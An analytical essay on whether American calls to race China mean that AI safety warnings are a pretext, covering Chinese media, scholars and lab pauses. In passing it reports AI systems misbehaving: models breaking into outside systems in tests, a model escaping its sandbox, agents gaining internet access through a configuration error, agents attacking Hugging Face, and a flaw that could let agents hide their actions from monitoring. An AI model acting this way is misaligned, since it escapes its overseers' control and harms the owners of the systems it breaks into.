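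If the details are right, Anthropic works closely with the American state against Chinese labs, and a Chinese company has good reason to be careful about what it types into Claude. But these details are poor evidence about whether Amodei fears a swarm of AI agents, because a company that feared one would also want to know who was misusing its models.

### China as the excuse

Some Chinese critics argued that Americans use China as an excuse to ignore AI risk, reversing the accusation that Americans use AI risk as an excuse to contain China.

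Xin Qiang, deputy director of Fudan University's Center for American Studies, warned that AI governance should not become a tool to lock in existing technological advantages. People quote this warning about what governance might become, and it sounds like a judgement on Amodei. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) gives his fuller argument. Xin wanted Washington to worry more about AI. He said that Americans feared China would catch up if they slowed down or tightened regulation, so containing China was taking up more of their attention, and safety and long-term risks were "in danger of being pushed aside".

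Chen's article appeared in the Global Times on 14 September, one day after the "Cold War playbook" commentary, and treated American warnings as news. Chen reported that Anthropic's models had broken into outside systems in four incidents during tests, and that OpenAI had classed its GPT-6 Astra model as a critical cybersecurity risk. Chen presented both as signs that advanced AI can go beyond the limits its developers set. The article also criticised Amodei for keeping China at the centre of the debate, but did not suggest that Amodei or OpenAI had invented the danger.

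Guancha's *“不能让中国追上”，美国AI巨头越来越鹰* (2026), published on 20 September, goes further. It opens by calling it absurd that many American AI executives and researchers seem to fear China's rise more than AI destroying humanity. It ends by accusing Silicon Valley and American politicians of playing up a "China threat" to distract from the industry's failings.

The Guancha article connects the September essay with the race proposals of 2024, which none of the Global Times pieces of 13, 14 and 24 September mentions. Guancha quoted Aschenbrenner's claim that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage, then wrote that the Commission had adopted this reasoning a few months later when it recommended its "Manhattan Project-like" programme. The order of events is right, but it doesn't prove influence, and the Commission's chapter on technology did not discuss AGI. Much of the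 article retells a report in The Guardian, so the link may not have originated with a Chinese reader. Guancha used the Commission's proposal to show how hawkish American technology circles had become, not to argue that risk warnings were a cover for hegemony.

Guancha also included people who do not fit that picture. It presented "mutual assured AI malfunction" as American aggression, although Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang devised the idea partly to explain why America should not attempt a monopoly. It gave Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, as a more extreme case because he would accept air strikes on foreign data centres. His demand is frightening, but he wants a worldwide halt that would also bind American labs, which is nearly the opposite of a race proposal. Guancha was more careful about the heads of the big companies, noting that Jensen Huang of Nvidia supports the use of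 Chinese models and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind rarely speaks about China in public.

Some American critics also accuse their compatriots of exaggerating the danger of China. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, an opinion piece written after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that September, describes the "China threat" as a performance by technology executives and the White House to justify an unpopular expansion of AI. Different Americans could be exaggerating the danger of AI to hurt China and exaggerating the danger of China to avoid dealing with AI, but Amodei could not easily be doing both.

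### One logic for both camps

Ten days after its first commentary, the Global Times argued that both sides of the American debate over slowing AI wanted to contain China and preserve American hegemony. Amodei wanted to slow down, while the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, stressed the need to stay ahead. Sputnik republished the article as *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) on 24 September, the day of Xi Jinping's visit to the White House.

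Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, told the newspaper that officials wanted to keep America's technological hegemony and that companies talked of slowing down to put pressure on China. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the slowdown a "face-saving excuse" for firms whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a trade institute, gave a psychological explanation, saying Americans assume "other countries will do to them what they would do to others".

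The argument is right that Trump and Amodei share an aim. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* notes that they agree on the need to stop China from catching up, and quotes Amodei's wish for a lead "as large as possible". But they disagree about how to achieve this. Although Amodei wanted to slow down and Trump refused to, Amodei was tougher on China over chips. Trump was willing to sell China Nvidia's H200 chips, and his administration had held back from sanctions over distillation.

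The slowdown itself also does little to contain China. Amodei's remarks about widening America's lead referred to the chip controls and the other measures against China. The slower pace would use up part of that lead, so he wanted America to slow down only as far as its lead allowed. Someone who cared only about containment could demand the controls without the slowdown. Some Western opponents, including Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, feared that the slowdown would help Beijing. ChinaTalk also expected limits on American labs to shrink the lead. A business motive can explain the slowdown better, because an agreement among the leading firms might protect them from newcomers, but the pretext would then serve profit rather than national dominance.

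Few American positions could count as evidence against the "one logic" argument, especially when it is combined with what Lu and Cai had written about chip sales in 2025.

| American position | Chinese interpretation |
|---|---|
| Slow down and tighten chip controls | Containment in the name of safety |
| Do not slow down | Open pursuit of hegemony |
| Sell China some advanced chips | A cleverer way to keep China behind |

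The same aim can lead to opposite policies, and in these cases the aim is real. But if a critic would have drawn the same conclusion whether Amodei had asked for a slowdown or opposed one, his request for a slowdown cannot be evidence of his motives.

An American who offered to give up part of the country's lead in return for safety would be better evidence against the claim. Salib and Eli Lifland come close. Salib would have Washington stop holding back China's AI in exchange for a joint slowdown, and Lifland would pause American research early to show Beijing that America was serious. The Global Times article discusses neither kind of proposal. Its experts could reply that such people don't run companies or governments, which is true for now. They could also point out that Lifland would resume development if talks failed and China seemed determined to race. But if that makes him a supporter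 of containment, the term applies to every American who would rather not lose the race.

Ma Jihua made one prediction that events could refute, which was that no company would really slow down. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," he said. Anthropic can admit outside evaluators and still build at full speed, so doing that does not disprove his prediction. It would be much better evidence against him if a leading American lab stopped training its best models, or shelved a finished one, without waiting for its rivals.

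## Chinese readers and scholars who drew other conclusions

By the time China's state newspapers attacked Amodei in September 2026, the country's technology media had been reporting on American essays about superintelligence for two years, mostly without hostility. Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, studied that coverage during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. His *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) covers 61 mainland sources, 85 per cent of which took no position on the essays they described.

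### Four American essays in Chinese

Duff chose four essays that predict superintelligent AI within a few years and treat rivalry with China as central. They were *Superintelligence Strategy*, Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, and *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues. In the scenario, an American and a Chinese company race to superintelligence, Chinese spies steal an American model, and AI wipes out humanity in one of the two endings.

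| Essay | Chinese sources | Share mentioning US-China competition | Likely readership |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | 13 | No separate figure | Hundreds of thousands |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | 6 | No separate figure | Hundreds of thousands |
| *AI 2027* | Over 20 | 60 per cent | Over 1 million |
| *The Adolescence of Technology* | Over 20 | 18 per cent | Over 1 million |

AI Era (新智元), a WeChat account with millions of followers, summarised Amodei's essay the day after he published it and called him "gentle and elegant", even though he campaigns for chip controls against China. Threads about the essay on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, drew nearly 280,000 views. One user compared humanity to people in the back of a car discussing where to eat while the front has already gone over a cliff.

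*Situational Awareness*, the essay closest to the Commission's proposal, attracted less interest. Some of the 13 articles about it appeared about a year after its publication, when Aschenbrenner's hedge fund had already made high returns, so some Chinese readers probably first heard of him as a successful investor. State media mostly did not cover the American texts, though The Paper (澎湃新闻), a state outlet, covered *AI 2027* and Amodei's essay. A state-backed think tank discussed *Superintelligence Strategy*.

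A technology journalist who retells an American essay without comment may believe it, doubt it or simply want readers, so a neutral summary doesn't necessarily mean agreement. The 61 sources also represent fewer than 61 separate judgements, because Chinese outlets copy one another. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, a survey of nine items, most of them from the first days after the scenario came out, found that several gave the same wrong length for it, 76 pages instead of 71.

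### The missing passages

Only 43 per cent of Duff's sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, and most of those did so in passing. Judging from his figures, only about half of the sources on *Situational Awareness* and *Superintelligence Strategy* mentioned it, although Aschenbrenner wrote about beating China and Hendrycks and his co-authors wrote about deterring it.

In the clearest example, Wall Street News (华尔街见闻), a Chinese financial news provider, published a nearly complete translation of *The Adolescence of Technology* that left out the paragraph in which Amodei singled out the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) as a threat. The translation kept his general argument that authoritarian governments could misuse AI to seize total control. Other outlets made smaller changes. A headhunting firm translated "CCP" as "large state entities", and another summary referred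 vaguely to the misuse of AI to seize power.

The earlier survey found the same habit in coverage of *AI 2027*. AI Era published a timeline with every Chinese element removed, and The Paper and the finance site Sina Finance both carried it. Someone uploaded 46 minutes of a three-hour interview with Kokotajlo to the video site Bilibili, and the excerpt stops before the part about a race with China. The most faithful short retelling had 24 views after two weeks. It presented the scenario as science fiction, which let its author mention Taiwan and the theft of American models.

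Both Duff and the survey's authors suspect self-censorship more than government orders. Anyone in mainland China could open the original essays, and a few Chinese writers did discuss the awkward passages. Duff also gives a commercial reason, that readers of technology news care more about new technology than about geopolitics.

Because the edited versions omitted the race argument, anyone who read only those versions could not have taken it as proof that American warnings are a pretext. Editors may also have made Amodei look less partisan than he is. The friendly coverage therefore doesn't show that Chinese readers considered the American wish to lead and found it harmless.

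The largest discussion in the *AI 2027* survey, a Zhihu thread that drew about 155,000 views within two weeks, suggests how readers may respond when they see the whole text. Its contributors seem to have read the scenario in English. Many objected to its hostile picture of China, and some suspected it was written to influence American policy. One contributor, Hu Yiming, placed it within an "AGI Manhattan Consensus" around OpenAI, and questioned both its assumptions about how hard AI is to control and its support for chip restrictions. Another user took the forecast more seriously because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had been accurate. The comparison with press coverage is rough, because people who post on Zhihu choose to argue, whereas reporters mostly summarise. Still, it fits the Global Times's account in September 2026, which centred on Amodei's remarks about China.

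Duff concluded in May 2026 that China had no coherent, state-led narrative about transformative AI. That was a fair reading of his material, but it describes the period before several state outlets made the same accusation against Amodei within two days. The survey had suggested watching for such a change. It predicted that if Beijing came to treat AGI as an urgent security matter, the government would block more foreign forecasts, tolerate less variety in domestic discussion and promote an official line. The survey was cautious about concluding from the availability of foreign forecasts that Beijing did not see AGI as urgent. *AI 2027*, which imagines a coup against the party, was available in China, but censors worry most about material that could mobilise crowds, and hardly anyone there was reading it yet.

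### Why AI is not the bomb

Academics discuss the rivalry with America openly. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Crossing the trap of the nuclear analogy"), Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) of Shanghai Jiao Tong University attacked the comparison between AI and nuclear technology that gives an AGI Manhattan Project its name. They did not discuss the Commission, and most of their examples were people who want to restrain AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would control its development as states control nuclear technology. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison wanted to prevent an AI arms race. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called in 2023 for a body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Su and Jia thought the comparison rests on two errors.

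Su and Jia called the first mistake the disruptive-technology error. People conclude that nuclear weapons and AI must be alike because each stood out from the other technologies of its time. They found large differences in how people develop the two technologies, what can go wrong and how governments can respond.

| | Nuclear technology | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Closed programmes and a limited range of uses | Open-source work and uses that nobody can list in advance |
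| Risk | Regulators know what the danger is but not where it lies | Nobody can foresee what the danger is or where it will appear |
| Control | A central authority with strong powers | Many overlapping national and international rules |

Su and Jia also questioned how much being first matters. They drew on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who disputes the common theory that great powers rise by mastering the leading technology of their age before others, as Britain did with steam. Ding argues that a country's rise depends on how widely the technology spreads. Electricity, for example, took about 50 years to raise productivity. If AI is similar, a country that reaches AGI a year before its rival may gain little from the lead.

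Aschenbrenner would reject the comparison with electricity, because the automated researchers he predicts would not have to wait for factories and offices to reorganise. So the value of a short lead depends on whether AI can speed up its own development and that of weapons, and we cannot learn that from the history of electricity or the atomic bomb.

Su and Jia feared the error would have three results. Governments would treat AI as politically decisive because everyone kept saying it was. They would make it a security matter and push research into secrecy, where open-source developers could no longer improve it. And they would spend so much on AI that they might miss the next important technology, much as most people had failed to predict this one.

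The second error concerns the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union led separate blocs that traded little with each other, while America and China depend on each other's economies and share the world with other powers. Su and Jia thought talk of a technology contest that one side must win could itself cause an arms race. They also thought Cold War methods would not work, because inspectors can watch for uranium, plutonium and large nuclear plants, but algorithms and data spread easily. They cited the American export controls of January 2025 as a Cold War policy based on a misunderstanding of AI, and DeepSeek's success as evidence that a blockade fails.

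This part of Su and Jia's case is too strong. The most advanced models need scarce chips and enormous data centres, which are easier to detect than an algorithm. In a July 2026 interview with the *People's Daily*, translated by Pekingnology (2026), Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, said that perhaps only China and the United States now have the resources to build such models. AI as a whole may spread like solar panels, as Su and Jia suggest, while a few companies keep control of its most dangerous systems.

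Su and Jia make a better point about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let the countries that already had the bomb keep it while others promised not to build one. They warned that if Americans propose similar controls for AI, latecomers will remember this and hurry to develop AI before the rules become fixed. Rules sincerely proposed for safety could thus speed up the race, which is a version of the effect claim.

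Su and Jia accused some Americans of bad faith. They wrote that people may use a historical comparison because they believe it or because it helps win support for a policy they already want, and that both happen when people compare AI with nuclear technology. They thought American hawks promoted the Cold War comparison to rally the public and justify a hard line on China. Their accusation concerned warnings of a Chinese threat, and they did not extend it to people who fear losing control of AI.

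They thought such people frightened the public too much. They cited research finding that expert warnings, not actual disasters, had made people worry about AI, and they wanted scholars to correct this. They recommended calmer comparisons, including the internet, electricity and even aspartame, which is useful only as an ingredient in other products. They also asked experts to separate near-term from long-term risks so that talk of superintelligence and doomsday does not displace every other topic.

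This advice assumes that people fear AI's dangers too much, which is hard to know if, as Su and Jia wrote, nobody can foresee what those dangers will be. They also noted that AI had not yet had a shock like the Cuban missile crisis, which pushed governments to control nuclear weapons. A year later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack was much smaller than the missile crisis, but experts could now point to an event as well as a theory.

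### Two roads to AGI

In 2025, Lu Chuanying and Cai Yue argued forcefully that America wanted permanent hegemony in AI. A year later, Lu was more even-handed in an essay for the collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy published the collection in June 2026, after Trump and Xi had agreed to start government talks on AI.

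Lu contrasts two approaches to AGI. He calls the American one "model-centric". A few large companies pursue AGI as the final goal by building ever more capable models, and the government helps with planning, research money and safety rules. This can produce rapid breakthroughs, but he thinks it commits the country to one technical path and leaves little room to change course if that path fails.

Lu calls the Chinese approach a "general-purpose infrastructure path", in which the state coordinates computing networks, data and access to practical uses so that AI capability spreads through factories and public services and several technical approaches can survive. Its weaknesses, he admits, are the cost of coordination and uncertainty about when a breakthrough will come. He notes that China's strategy documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI, but he still describes China as moving towards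 it.

His account makes American policy look more unified than it was. He lists White House documents from 2016 to the Genesis Mission of November 2025 as steps towards AGI, although the Genesis Mission does not have AGI as its goal. He omits the Commission's proposal, the one official document that openly called for an AGI programme.

American researchers disagree about how far China's approach differs from the American "race to AGI". Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) comes close to Lu's view, and describes Chinese companies as taking a different approach even as they rush to build world-class models. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) agrees that China is ahead in spreading AI through society, but says that Beijing has not reduced its support for AGI research. According to CSET, China funds several routes at once, including large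 language models, brain-inspired AI, brain-computer interfaces, and AI in robots. The absence of AGI from strategy documents is therefore poor evidence that China does not want it.

Lu did not apply his contrast to American risk warnings, but it gives another reason to doubt that a slowdown would preserve American dominance. If America has concentrated on frontier models and China on putting AI to use, an agreement to slow down frontier models would set America back more, because China could go on installing AI in hospitals and factories. The argument is weaker if CSET is right that China is also seriously pursuing AGI, and it does not apply to chip controls, which hold back both frontier models and the use of AI.

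Lu describes the two roads as rational choices by countries with different institutions, and says neither is simply better. He was more critical of the industry in another comment from 2026, saying that companies and engineers, rather than academics, had largely defined AGI, and that forecasts of its arrival were generally too optimistic. These remarks don't establish that companies exaggerate AI's power out of self-interest, since people can be too optimistic without being dishonest.

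In *China's AI Strategy* (September 2025), Di Dongsheng, a professor of international relations at Renmin University in Beijing, compares the American pursuit of AGI to a Daoist's search for immortality. He writes that Americans believe a large model will one day have a sudden moment of enlightenment and become godlike. In his account, they fear that China will reach that moment first, and they are counting on reaching it themselves to beat China. Chinese people, he claims, do not believe in gods and prefer AI that works like an experienced craftsman.

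The joke contains a different explanation of American behaviour. Di accepts that the United States wants to win, but he thinks Americans sincerely believe in superintelligence and are probably wrong, which would make their warnings about it honest but unreliable. He suspects that the American industry takes comfort in the idea because it is under pressure from Chinese competitors, and he expects the investment bubble around superintelligence to burst before 2031.

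His own advice was no less competitive. He wanted China to use subsidies, finance and diplomacy to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI, even at a loss. Some of his evidence for the bubble is now out of date. He reported that some firms had found programming with AI less efficient than by hand, but within a year Amodei was worried because AI had begun to speed up its own development.

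### Real risks and a harmful story

Xiao Qian, the deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, comes closer to the Americans on the danger itself. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (March 2026), she wrote that China and the United States might never become partners in AI, but that they shared a responsibility not to contribute to "systemic, or even existential, risk". In the June collection she describes talks in which Chinese and American experts, whatever their politics, had similar worries about loss of control, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the misuse of biology.

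In *Beyond the AI Race*, she makes three objections to the story of an AI race. The story hides how far AI depends on supply chains, researchers and open-source work that cross borders. It rewards speed, which makes companies and governments less willing to share information about dangers. It also increases distrust, because each side starts to see even the other's defensive or precautionary measures as strategic moves.

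The third reason could explain the pretext claim. Suppose an American laboratory proposes a limit on training because it fears losing control of a model. A Chinese official who thinks of AI as a race will first ask whom the limit slows down. The official's suspicion is understandable even if it's wrong, and Americans who describe AI as a race have helped create it. Xiao makes only the general point.

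She adds that governments may misread accidents in the same way. If an AI system malfunctions and damages another country's network, that country may mistake the failure for an attack and retaliate before anyone knows what happened. So she wants channels for reporting AI incidents, shared work on safety tests and joint exercises. She would have no reason to propose these measures if she thought the Americans had invented the risks.

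Two other contributors to the June collection start from the same position. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the centre, would like the two countries to see themselves as "co-risk bearers" as well as technological competitors, and lists loss of control over advanced systems among the problems that neither can solve alone. Qi Haotian of Peking University, writing about military AI, is unusually frank that both sides are seeking an advantage. He says that both want to use AI to change the situation in their own favour, not merely to protect the status quo, and that they could "win the race but lose security". Like Zhu Songchun's call for a Chinese AGI programme, his account suggests that both countries wish to lead, so that wish is not a sign of particular bad faith among Americans.

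These authors have reasons to favour dialogue, and a sceptic could say they tell Americans what they hope to hear. Their centre has held 14 rounds of unofficial AI talks with the Brookings Institution since 2019. According to the Chinese edition of the collection, the centre also does research for the foreign ministry and the science ministry. The collection suited official policy too, since the two presidents had just agreed to talk.

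Warnings that Chinese scientists give to Chinese audiences are harder to dismiss in that way. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examines three such scientists, mostly through speeches and articles in Chinese that nobody promoted abroad. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the state-backed Beijing Academy of AI, wrote about machines that might surpass the human brain as early as 2015. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. He probably would not have signed if he had seen such appeals as an American plot to stop China.

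Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, said in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants safety to advance as fast as capability, and his laboratory does some of the best safety research in China.

Logogram points out that public statements by Chinese experts need careful reading. The experts avoid contradicting the party, and some may talk about AI risk because it makes them look farsighted. Zhang is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, so Chinese critics' suspicion of Anthropic could apply to him too. Huang later said that building stronger shields was better than blunting the spear, but his academy has produced little safety research.

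Still, in his interview with *People's Daily*, the party's own newspaper, Xue called loss of control the most worrying of the three main kinds of AI risk. He said that AI might enter a cycle of improving itself without human engineers, that nobody could then know how capable it would become, and that people must avoid that stage. Anthropic had given much the same warning in June in *When AI Builds Itself*, the report that the Fudan centre suspected of advertising the company to investors. Xue had no shares to sell, and his agreement shows that a Chinese scholar can share the fear without wanting an American lead, though it doesn't show what Anthropic's motives were.

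Scholars who take the danger seriously can still object to American terms. A commentary from Fudan University's Center for American Studies supports shared incident reports, compatible safety tests and limits on high-risk uses of AI. But it rejects any arrangement in which one side writes the standards and the other submits to inspection, objecting to the effect of such rules rather than to anyone's motives.

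Xiao held both governments to a similar standard in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), published on 3 September. She faulted Washington for wanting to discuss shared risks while treating China's advanced AI as a threat and adding sanctions. She faulted Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda for the talks, which left Americans to decide much of what the two sides would discuss. She also discussed American restrictions on Chinese technology alongside Alibaba's ban on using Claude inside the company, which came after a Chinese government database listed a security flaw in Claude.

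Nine days later Amodei published his essay. Xiao criticised it in the Global Times, though she still thought AI was dangerous. She thought Americans wanted to stay ahead and that Amodei was also looking after his business.

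## Whether a call to race shows that safety warnings are insincere

People who infer from American calls to race that American safety warnings are a pretext tend to write about "Washington" or "the United States" as if it were one person. But the inference can only apply to Americans who both want the United States to lead and warn of the dangers, and many do only one.

### Who calls for a race and who warns

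The Commission wanted a race but gave no safety warnings, and much the same is true of the Trump administration. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. Transformer quotes David Sacks, then his AI adviser, complaining that the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Stanciuc reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026) that when Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, and called the people asking for a slowdown a negative force. Garekar reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) that Trump's allies dismissed the warnings as overblown or self-serving. The administration isn't using the warnings to disguise its motives, because it tells the public to ignore them.

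Private remarks by senior Biden administration officials would serve a Chinese critic much better than the Commission's recommendation does, because they contrast with what officials said in public. In January 2025 Axios reporters described what the officials had told them in private, "regardless of what was said in public". The officials had some worries about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but every move was "calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces the passage. However, the words are the reporters' summary of unnamed officials, and the passage does not mention loss of control. Officials can also worry about a danger and still consider a rival the greater concern.

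Outside government, many of the people who warn about AI want everyone to stop, including Americans. Tegmark opposes a race, and Hendrycks opposes an attempt at monopoly. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark heads, collected over 50,000 signatures for a moratorium on superintelligence, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. In Congress, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), which also reports that Casar thinks Amodei's proposals are far too weak. If the bill passed and China kept developing such AI, America would lose its lead.

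Many Chinese scientists fear the same dangers. China's cybersecurity standards body has also told companies to be careful with models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves, as Wasil and Durgin report in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024).

That leaves the heads of a few American laboratories, above all Amodei, who warns about the dangers of AI, wants America to stay ahead, and sells the technology.

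### Whether an open aim can be a mask

A pretext is a stated reason that hides the real one. Amodei and Anthropic openly state both their concern about safety and their wish for America to lead. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, also states both in its August 2026 recommendations on AI that does AI research. According to the summary in Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they include extending the American lead "to buy more time to manage risks and increase US leverage in international negotiations". IFP also wants Washington to use its AI dialogue with Beijing to jointly write guidelines for those risks. A Chinese official can find the wish to lead stated openly in these recommendations.

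A speaker who openly gives two reasons can still misstate how much each one counts. For example, someone might defend chip controls mainly as a safety measure but want them just as much if AI were harmless. Amodei probably would still want them, because he also fears what an authoritarian government could do with powerful AI that worked perfectly. Safety is therefore an extra reason for him to support the controls. A critic who calls the safety warnings themselves a pretext has to argue that he would not give them if China were not a rival.

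The dates count against the claim that Amodei's safety warnings are insincere. He writes that he began working on AI's risks in 2016, before Anthropic existed. Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China published its national plan, and the main chip controls came five years later. So he was worried about the risks before there was much of a race. He may since have found that honest fear useful for another purpose, but that would be exploiting a risk, which is also what most of the Chinese critics allege.

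A warning can be true even if it is made cynically. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, found a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. This evidence doesn't depend on Amodei's motives, which matter most for claims that outsiders can't check, such as his forecast about a swarm of agents taking over the internet.

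### A worked example

A call to race can be evidence that a safety warning is insincere, but it isn't proof. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often people make such calls when their warnings are insincere than when they are sincere.

Suppose 2,000 company heads warn about AI, and half of them are sincere. Of the sincere heads, 60 per cent also call for an American lead, as do 90 per cent of the insincere ones. Some of these heads then pause training at their own firms. Sincere heads do so 30 per cent of the time, and the last two rows give two guesses about how often insincere heads would.

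| Group | Sincere | Insincere | Share who are sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| All who warn | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Those who also call for a lead | 600 | 900 | 40% |
| Those who then pause, if 5% of insincere firms would | 180 | 45 | 80% |
| Those who then pause, if 20% of insincere firms would | 180 | 180 | 50% |

The call for a lead lowers the probability that the speaker is sincere from 50 to 40 per cent, which justifies somewhat more suspicion but is far from proof of pretext. The fall is small because many sincere people also call for a lead. Anyone who accepts Aschenbrenner's argument that only a country well ahead has time to be careful has a safety reason to want one. If 90 per cent of sincere speakers called for a lead, we would learn nothing about sincerity from the call.

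A reader's prior belief about a speaker's sincerity matters more than the speaker's call to race. A reader who begins 80 per cent confident that the speaker is sincere ends at 73 per cent after the same call, and one who begins at 20 per cent ends at 14. An admirer of Amodei and a Global Times columnist can therefore both reason correctly from the same words and still disagree almost as much as before.

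A pause can change the figure much more, but only if insincere firms would rarely pause. If a fifth of insincere firms would pause anyway, because of a lawsuit or a security hole, the figure only returns to 50 per cent.

A firm that does not pause, however, loses little credibility. With the 5 per cent guess, the estimated chance that its warnings are sincere drops from 40 per cent to 33. Even a sincere firm has a strong reason not to pause, because its rivals would continue if it stopped alone, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes.

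### Pauses after accidents

OpenAI had already slowed down when Ma Jihua predicted that no company really would. Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that the company paused its frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. At the end of that month the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic, whose models had broken into outside systems during tests, said in August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

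These decisions caused delays and presumably cost money, so they are some evidence that the warnings are sincere. But each followed an accident or a bad test result. A chief executive who thought all talk of catastrophe was nonsense would still stop training if his agents were breaking into other people's computers, because the victims might sue. He would also hesitate to sell a product that does things its users haven't authorised. The 20 per cent guess therefore fits these cases better than the 5 per cent one.

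The September pause was also short. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after barring internet access and having teams of agents look for ways out. Its post *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes agents that found new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. This is serious safety work, but any company would do it to get back to training.

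### Anthropic's delay in November

Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next model is a better test. Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining, the long first stage of building the model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied by January. Anthropic also held back new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to Amodei, relays these details and adds that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in an industry where the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

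Anthropic had just sold shares to the public, and they rose about 8 per cent on the morning after the announcement, according to a Reuters report that Michael Parekh relays in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, but a gesture that pleases investors isn't obviously a sacrifice. Some of the work also protects the company's own property. Anthropic wanted to secure the new model against theft and had found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*.

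Anthropic also now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve future ones, though it may use the model for safety work during that time. Amodei wants a law that would make every American frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. The difference does little to show whether his warnings are sincere, because a sincere laboratory that feared losing ground would also choose a shorter wait for itself than the one it wanted the law to require of everyone.

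Since mid-October Anthropic has also given six METR researchers access much like that of its employees. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a conservative opinion piece, calls this sort of oversight a sham, claiming that Amodei's friends and associates run the organisations that would do it. The piece goes too far, since its own summary of his plan includes tests by government agencies. But it is fair to question METR's independence. METR's criticism of OpenAI does not settle the question, because OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival, and a METR report that damaged Anthropic would be more convincing evidence of independence.

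Zvi, a blogger who follows AI closely, shares Amodei's fears but thinks Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate, which makes his assessment in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* useful. Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Zvi replies that the company sometimes makes such sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice. Critics and defenders can therefore both find plenty of examples if they look only for decisions that support their view.

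### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to "support an international effort" to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number of signatories later passed 1,300. Besides Amodei, they included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety work at Google DeepMind, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, according to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

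Signing the letter committed people to little. They asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible if it became necessary, but did not agree to slow down in the meantime. Still, the number of signatures from competing firms makes a pretext less likely. One chief executive can hide his motives, but a pretext on this scale would require many hundreds of researchers either to share the secret or to be fooled about their own field, and many of them would lose money if AI progress slowed. Their request for an international effort also fits badly with a plan to shut China out.

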